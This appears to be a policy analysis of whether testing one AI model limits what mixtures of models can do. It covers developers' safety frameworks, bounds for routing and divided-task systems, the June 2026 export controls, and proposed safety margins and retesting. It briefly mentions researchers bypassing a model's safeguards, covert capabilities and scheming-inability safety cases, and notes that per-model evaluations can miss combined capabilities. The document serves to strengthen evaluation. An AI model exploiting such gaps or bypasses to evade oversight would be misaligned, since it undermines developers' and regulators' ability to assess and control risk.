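|---|---|---|---|
| What developers assess | One AI system | Each advanced model, in its foreseeable uses | Each Anthropic model, with similar ones grouped |
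| Tools and scaffolds | Match the attacker | Match attackers and expected use | No clause |
| Other companies' models | Available to attackers, but not mentioned as part of the tests | Count as tools and as a possible source of risk | Used for comparison |
| Safety margin | Conservative thresholds, no figure | Required, no figure | No clause |
| Reasons to reassess | New threats | Material changes in tools, use or integrations, and regular updates | More capable Anthropic models, and regular reports |

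### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, so its clauses on elicitation and integration apply to them in addition to their own frameworks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which new capabilities could cause severe harm, one of which is biology and chemistry. In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The newer document has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess.

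Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also built around capability levels that would call for additional safeguards, and the company undertakes to check for these levels throughout a model's life. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the April 2026 version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement and its limited external accountability. A company that relies on its own judgement about what to test can also decide whether to include other companies' models.

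*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published policies of this kind. It includes capability thresholds among the elements the policies share. It uses the version of Anthropic's policy from before the 2026 rewrite.

### Evidence from published assessments

A public summary that doesn't mention testing a model as part of a mixture is weak evidence that the company did not run such a test. Under the Code, a signatory must tell the AI Office how it elicited the model's abilities and what it assumed about integration with other systems. But any public version need only describe the results at a high level, and the company can remove sensitive details.

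The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed with the Code's requirements. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and results from five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both methods give a single model more opportunity to succeed, which partly substitutes for testing a mixture.

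Testing a mixture is also difficult because a developer usually has a version with few safeguards only of its own model, not of its rivals'. Developers often need such versions because a refusal can look like a lack of ability. A developer could use the rivals' public versions, which an attacker would also have to use, or an open model whose safeguards an attacker could remove. An independent evaluator with special access to several companies' models could run a more thorough test. The Code already requires signatories to give some outside evaluators free access to versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

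Developers sometimes rely on more than a model's inability to cause harm. The argument about misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) consists of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act without being noticed. Others concern the models' tendencies and the safeguards around them, so the overall conclusion could still hold if the first claim were somewhat wrong. The report lists as a limitation that covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

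Outside reviewers can challenge these judgements. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers used a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. They agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's policy requires external reviews to cover several topics, including the strength of the report's reasoning. It does not require them to cover other companies' models, although a reviewer could raise these when assessing the reasoning.

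Developers of some of the strongest models can no longer make an inability argument in every area. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out what its framework calls "critical" cyber capabilities in its then-upcoming model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A safety case for Astra would therefore have to rely on safeguards against cyberattacks, whether people use the model alone or in a mixture.

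## Whether one model's assessment limits what a mixture can do

Suppose a developer tests a model, F, on tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, and F fails most of them. This doesn't show that every system containing F would fail them too. To conclude that about a selection system, which returns one of its members' answers, the developer also needs the other members' results. For a system that divides a task into steps, even the results of all its members are not enough.

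### The limit for a selection system

Let f be the share of tasks on which F succeeds, and u the share on which F fails and at least one other member succeeds. A selection system can succeed only on these two groups of tasks, so

A(selection) ≤ f + u.

This is the 1 − β limit with F's contribution written separately. Assessing F measures f but not u, which can be anything from 0 to 1 − f. If F solves 30% of the tasks, the system's limit could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

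Knowing that F is the best of three models helps a little. Each of the others then solves at most 30%, so u is at most 60% and the limit can still be as high as 90%. The table shows how the limit falls as the developer learns more about the other two.

| What the developer knows about the other two models | Limit for a selection system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Each solves at most 30% | 90% |
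| Each solves 30%, independently of the others | 65.7% |
| Each solves 30%, with a correlation of 0.5 between every two models | 40.5% to 51% |
| They succeed only where F does | 30% |

The fourth row is probably the most realistic, since Chen found an average error correlation of 0.46 on the mix of easier benchmarks. That row gives a range because correlations between pairs don't determine how often all three models fail together.

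A system can fall well short of a high limit. In Pappu and colleagues' teams, 47.5% of the problems from Humanity's Last Exam were solved by at least one member, but the teams solved only 28%.

The inference is much safer when scores are close to zero. If F is the best of three models and solves 1% of the tasks, a mixture of the three can solve at most 3%. But F has to be the best on these particular tasks, and the highest average score does not guarantee that, as GPT-5's score on software repairs showed.

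### Systems that divide the work

The limit f + u applies only when each member attempts the whole task, not when members do different steps, such as the planner and executor that each completed 9% of tasks alone and 81% together.

Combining a model with one that is weaker overall can be enough to improve on it. Suppose a task has five steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds independently of the others. Model F is good at the first four steps and bad at the last. Model G is poor at most of the task but fairly good at the last step.

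| | Each of steps 1 to 4 | Step 5 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| F alone | 95% | 5% | 4.1% |
| G alone | 20% | 60% | 0.1% |
| F does steps 1 to 4, G does step 5 | 95% | 60% | 48.9% |

A selector that chose perfectly between the two models' whole attempts would succeed on at most 4.2% of tasks. Dividing the work between the models raises that to almost half, provided that G can continue from F's work. If an assessment scored only whole tasks, both models would appear nearly harmless, and G would not seem worth testing as a partner.

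*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves with a minimal example that checking components one at a time gives no formal guarantee about the system built from them. In the example, a forbidden capability requires two other capabilities at once. One agent has the first and another has the second, so neither can reach the forbidden capability alone, but together they can. The proof doesn't show how often real models complement each other in this way.

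A different limit applies to divided tasks. If every way of completing a task includes a certain step, the system cannot succeed more often than its members can manage that step. In the example, if G also succeeded at step 5 only 5% of the time, the pair could complete at most 10% of tasks by sharing out the steps. A developer could therefore strengthen an inability argument by showing that no available model can do some necessary step, but would also have to show that nobody can avoid the step or split it into easier parts.

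### The case for relying on F's results

Developers who assess one model at a time rely on the inference, though they seldom state it. Chen's results are probably the best evidence for it, but Chen studied the accuracy and cost of commercial systems and did not consider dangerous tasks.

Mixtures have mostly achieved small gains. The best routers in recent tests beat the best single model by less than 3 points in most cases, and Fugu-Ultra beat the best member for each benchmark by an average of 1.5 points. If F is 20 points below a danger threshold, a few extra points would not change the conclusion.

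Strong models also tend to fail on the same hard questions. On Chen's science questions without answer options, more than half of the best model's mistakes were on questions that every other model missed too. Dangerous tasks that F fails may be harder still. If so, a larger share of them should be tasks that every other model fails too.

F alone can achieve part of a mixture's gain through repeated attempts. If F has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, ten attempts and a reliable check will solve it 65% of the time. In OpenRouter's test, merging two answers from one model produced almost three quarters of the gain from mixing two models. An assessment that allows F many attempts therefore already includes some of a mixture's benefit, and a safety margin can cover the rest if it is modest.

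This argument is weaker for tasks that F cannot solve, because more attempts by F add nothing, while a different model might succeed. Chen's evidence about routers also comes only from the easier benchmarks, where the best model already scored about 92%. The larger collections of results did not include the text of the questions, so Chen could not train a router on them. Nobody has shown that routers gain equally little on tasks where F scores 10% or 30%.

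### The case against

The most direct objection is that different models are better at different steps. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a system that searches code for security flaws that engineers can then fix, and argues that "No single model is best at every stage". One strong model does the hardest reasoning, cheaper models challenge its findings in bulk, and a second strong model gives an independent opinion.

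In May 2026, Microsoft's MDASH scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known software flaws, using generally available models. The next entry on the leaderboard scored 83.1%. Microsoft did not report results for a version with the same model in every role, so mixing models may account for only part of the lead. Its explanation of why single-model systems missed two Windows flaws depends largely on analysing code in stages, which one model could also do.

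The size of the lead also depends on the scoring. A later version of MDASH gives about nine tasks in ten to a small model that Microsoft trained for security work, and the rest to GPT-5.4. Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, reported a score of 95.95% for this version, compared with 83.2% to 85.6% for four other models. Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) repeated the comparison. The 95.95% figure counts any input that crashes the program. The score is 90.4% if only inputs that trigger the known flaw count, and 86.3% if the system must commit to a single input. The lead over the best of the other models therefore ranges from less than one point to about ten, depending on which rule produced their scores.

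Other researchers object to single-model assessments on more general grounds. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a "patchwork" hypothesis, in which a network of agents with complementary skills reaches general human-level ability even though no single agent has it. The hypothesis depends on the cost of having agents work together. If deploying them remains expensive, the network stays sparse and the risk from its combined ability arrives later.

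*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a related objection to Google DeepMind's published argument that its models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while avoiding detection. The reviewers replied that turning a model into an agent can increase its practical awareness of its situation, so the ability to scheme might come from the whole stack of components around the model. That can happen even if the stack contains only one model, and adding others gives the assessors more to check.

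F's partners also change after its assessment, and a new one may be good at the step that F cannot do. A group's ability can also rise while its members stay the same. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) models a population of agents that sort themselves into complementary roles, such as coder and reviewer. An operator can trigger a sudden rise in the modelled group's ability just by improving how the agents communicate and pass work to one another, and "per-agent capability evaluations will not detect it". This result is theoretical, but Sakana AI's work on trained orchestrators is broadly consistent with it, since training the planner raised the score with similar members.

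Finally, a small change in the average can hide larger changes on individual tasks. Suppose F solves 80 of 100 tasks, and a router that includes F solves six of the others but fails four that F could do. The average rises by only two points. But whoever has the router usually has F as well, and the two together solve 86 tasks. People who want to misuse AI can also use more than one model. The net gain of two matters most for a product, but the six newly solved tasks matter more for a safety case, because its argument may depend on F failing one of them.

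Large differences occur on particular kinds of task. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) reports 48.3 for the new Fugu Ultra on Chartography, a test of reading charts and other visual data, against 29.5 for Fable 5 and 27.3 for Opus 5. Fugu Ultra neither led nor tied for first on three of the eight benchmarks in the announcement. The announcement doesn't give scores for all the member models, so one of them may already have been strong on Chartography.

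### The export controls of June 2026

In the summer of 2026, a government restricted two models by name while a company sold a mixture of other models as their equal.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not verify nationality on short notice, so it suspended both models for everyone.

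Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that lawyers began to analyse the order before the government had published it. The law firm Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to treat a model itself, and remote access to it, as an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed Anthropic's response to problems with the release. Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much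 smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again the next day and restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.

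Sakana AI launched Fugu for general sale during those 18 days. The company described Fugu-Ultra as "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, and promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Constantin (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*, reported that 360 Security, a Beijing company, was also offering an alternative. Similar controls on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both American models, would have removed two of the three named models in Fugu's pool. Sakana AI says Fugu would route around such a loss, but does not say how much its scores would fall.

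The comparison used the developers' own scores for Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, taking the higher where both were available. That is a demanding standard, but "shoulder-to-shoulder" still allows for large gaps. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 scored 80.3%, according to the blog Build Fast with AI, the only source here for that figure. Fugu-Ultra, the mixture, scored 73.7%, and its best member, Opus 4.8, scored 69.2%. If all three figures are comparable, mixing closed about two fifths of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. On other benchmarks, the best member already scored almost as high as Fugu-Ultra, so mixing contributed little to the apparent parity.

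These results provide little evidence about dangerous capabilities. The government was concerned about finding and exploiting software flaws. The launch benchmarks measure general programming, science, reasoning and the handling of long texts, and a model that is good at repairing software may not be equally good at attacking it.

More relevant evidence came in July, when Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reported a score of 86.9% on CyberGym for an orchestrator built for defensive security, and described this as comparable to GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos Preview. Axios put those two models at around 83%. This is reasonable evidence that an orchestrated system can match restricted models on one kind of security task. But in its default setting, CyberGym supplies the vulnerable source code and a description of the flaw. It does not measure how often a system would find an unknown flaw without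 that help, or what it could do against a defended target. The comparison also uses Mythos Preview rather than Mythos 5, the model named in Anthropic's account of the controls.

Sakana AI warns that a high score "is only the beginning of the story" and that companies need security experts to get useful results from such a system. The warning is sensible, although Sakana AI sells that expertise. Benchmark scores also leave out safeguards and access rules. Sakana AI reviews each application to use Fugu-Cyber, and the developers of the system's member models may block some requests.

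The episode shows a weakness in controls that apply to named models, since other models, alone or combined, may be similarly capable without being covered. But it is a poor example of a mixture crossing a danger threshold that none of its members crossed alone, because, according to Anthropic, single older models could already do what had prompted the order.

### A safety margin based on measured gains

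A developer could measure how much mixtures gain on harmless tasks and require F to stay at least that far below the danger threshold. This takes little work, because much of the data already exists and the developer needs no access to other companies' models. It also gives some protection against mixtures nobody has built yet.

The difficulty is applying a gain measured on one set of tasks to another. Suppose F solves 30% of a set of dangerous tasks and the threshold is 50%. The table applies three measured gains to F, first by adding the same number of percentage points and then by removing the same share of failures.

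| Where the gain was measured | Best single model | Mixture | F plus the same points | F with the same share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu-Ultra on SWE-Bench Pro | 69.2% | 73.7% | 34.5% | 40.2% |
| OpenRouter's Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on DRACO | 60.0% | 67.6% | 37.6% | 43.3% |
| Land's mixture on ARC-AGI-2 | 54.2% | 72.9% | 48.7% | 58.6% |

With the largest gain, F stays below the threshold under one method and crosses it under the other. Neither method is clearly right. At an initial score of 5%, the second method would put F at 44%, which is probably far too high, because the other members are likely to fail such hard tasks too. A developer should use gains measured on tasks where single models score about as low as F does on the dangerous tasks.

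All three gains also include the benefit of extra attempts or steps. If F's own assessment already allowed many attempts, adding the full gain would count that benefit twice. Overestimating the mixture's capability in this way may be acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises against ignoring small increases in capability, and gives a 10% rise in accuracy as an example of an increase that evaluators could detect even though it is less than "significant".

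If the developer can run the other members on the dangerous tasks, Chen's test gives a margin based on those tasks. When every member fails all 40 tasks, we can be 97.5% confident that a selection system would succeed on at most 8.8% of similar tasks. With 100 tasks, the figure falls to 3.6%. The calculation requires a random sample of tasks, but experts usually choose dangerous-capability tests by hand. It also does not cover systems that divide the work among members.

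### Tests of F with its strongest partners

Testing F inside a mixture directly measures the mixture's ability on the tasks that matter. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* says that evaluating interactions between models is necessary, and warns that testing models individually may understate the risk.

Such a test needs at least three arrangements with the same tools and budget. In this invented example, the danger threshold is 14 out of 40 tasks.

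| Arrangement | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| F alone, with repeated attempts | 9 |
| The best mixture without F | 8 |
| The best mixture with F | 15 |

F passes its assessment alone, but the mixture that includes it crosses the threshold. In the second row, the other models solve eight tasks without F, so F adds seven. If they had already solved 14 without it, withholding F would have reduced the danger very little. Anthropic applies similar reasoning in its proposed scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses, which gives a low score for capability gain when widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do the same thing. A developer applying that scale would have to decide whether "tools" includes mixtures of those models.

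Choosing the partners is harder than running the tests. F can be paired with any of 14 other models or grouped with any of the 91 pairs of them, and each combination can divide a task in many ways. Overall strength is a poor guide, as the five-step example showed. Evaluators could instead record the step at which F fails each task and look for models that can continue from there. Microsoft says that trying a new model in MDASH takes one configuration change, so replacing a partner should be easy once evaluators have built a suitable system.

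A failed attempt is weaker evidence here than in a test of F alone, because the evaluators may have chosen the wrong partners or divided the work badly. They may also lack versions of rival models without safeguards. Governments could be better placed to run such tests. Anthropic has committed to giving US government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and Mayer Brown reports that another developer previewed its models to the government in June. An agency with access to both companies' models could test them together before either went on general sale, although Anthropic's commitment does not mention joint tests.

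### Retesting when the pool changes

A test of a model with partners becomes outdated when better partners appear. Fugu-Ultra went on sale to the public in June 2026, and by 11 September Sakana AI had released two newer versions. The second, Fugu Ultra v2, left out Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra, so its pool could still gain three stronger members. A developer that updated its assessment every six months could miss several such changes.

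Retesting everything after every release would be expensive. If four companies each released a major model every two months, each company would face 18 releases a year from the other three, or about one every three weeks. Evaluators could use a quick screen to decide which new models to test fully. They would keep F's partial work from every task it failed, then have each new model attempt those tasks twice, once from the beginning and once from the point where F got stuck.

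Suppose F solved 9 of 40 tasks. If a new model solves two of the other 31 from scratch, a system that selects between the two models can solve at most 11. If the new model also completes eight more by continuing F's work, the pair has solved 19, and the evaluators should run a full test. The screen would miss cases in which the new model helps earlier, for example by giving F a better plan.

A better orchestrator can raise a mixture's score with the same pool, so a mixture should be retested when its orchestrator changes as well as when it gains new members. Sakana AI knows when it retrains an orchestrator or changes its pool, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may learn of it only from an announcement, and a private operator might never announce it. For mixtures sold as products, the operator is therefore in the best position to retest, or at least to tell the developers of the member models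 that a retest is due.
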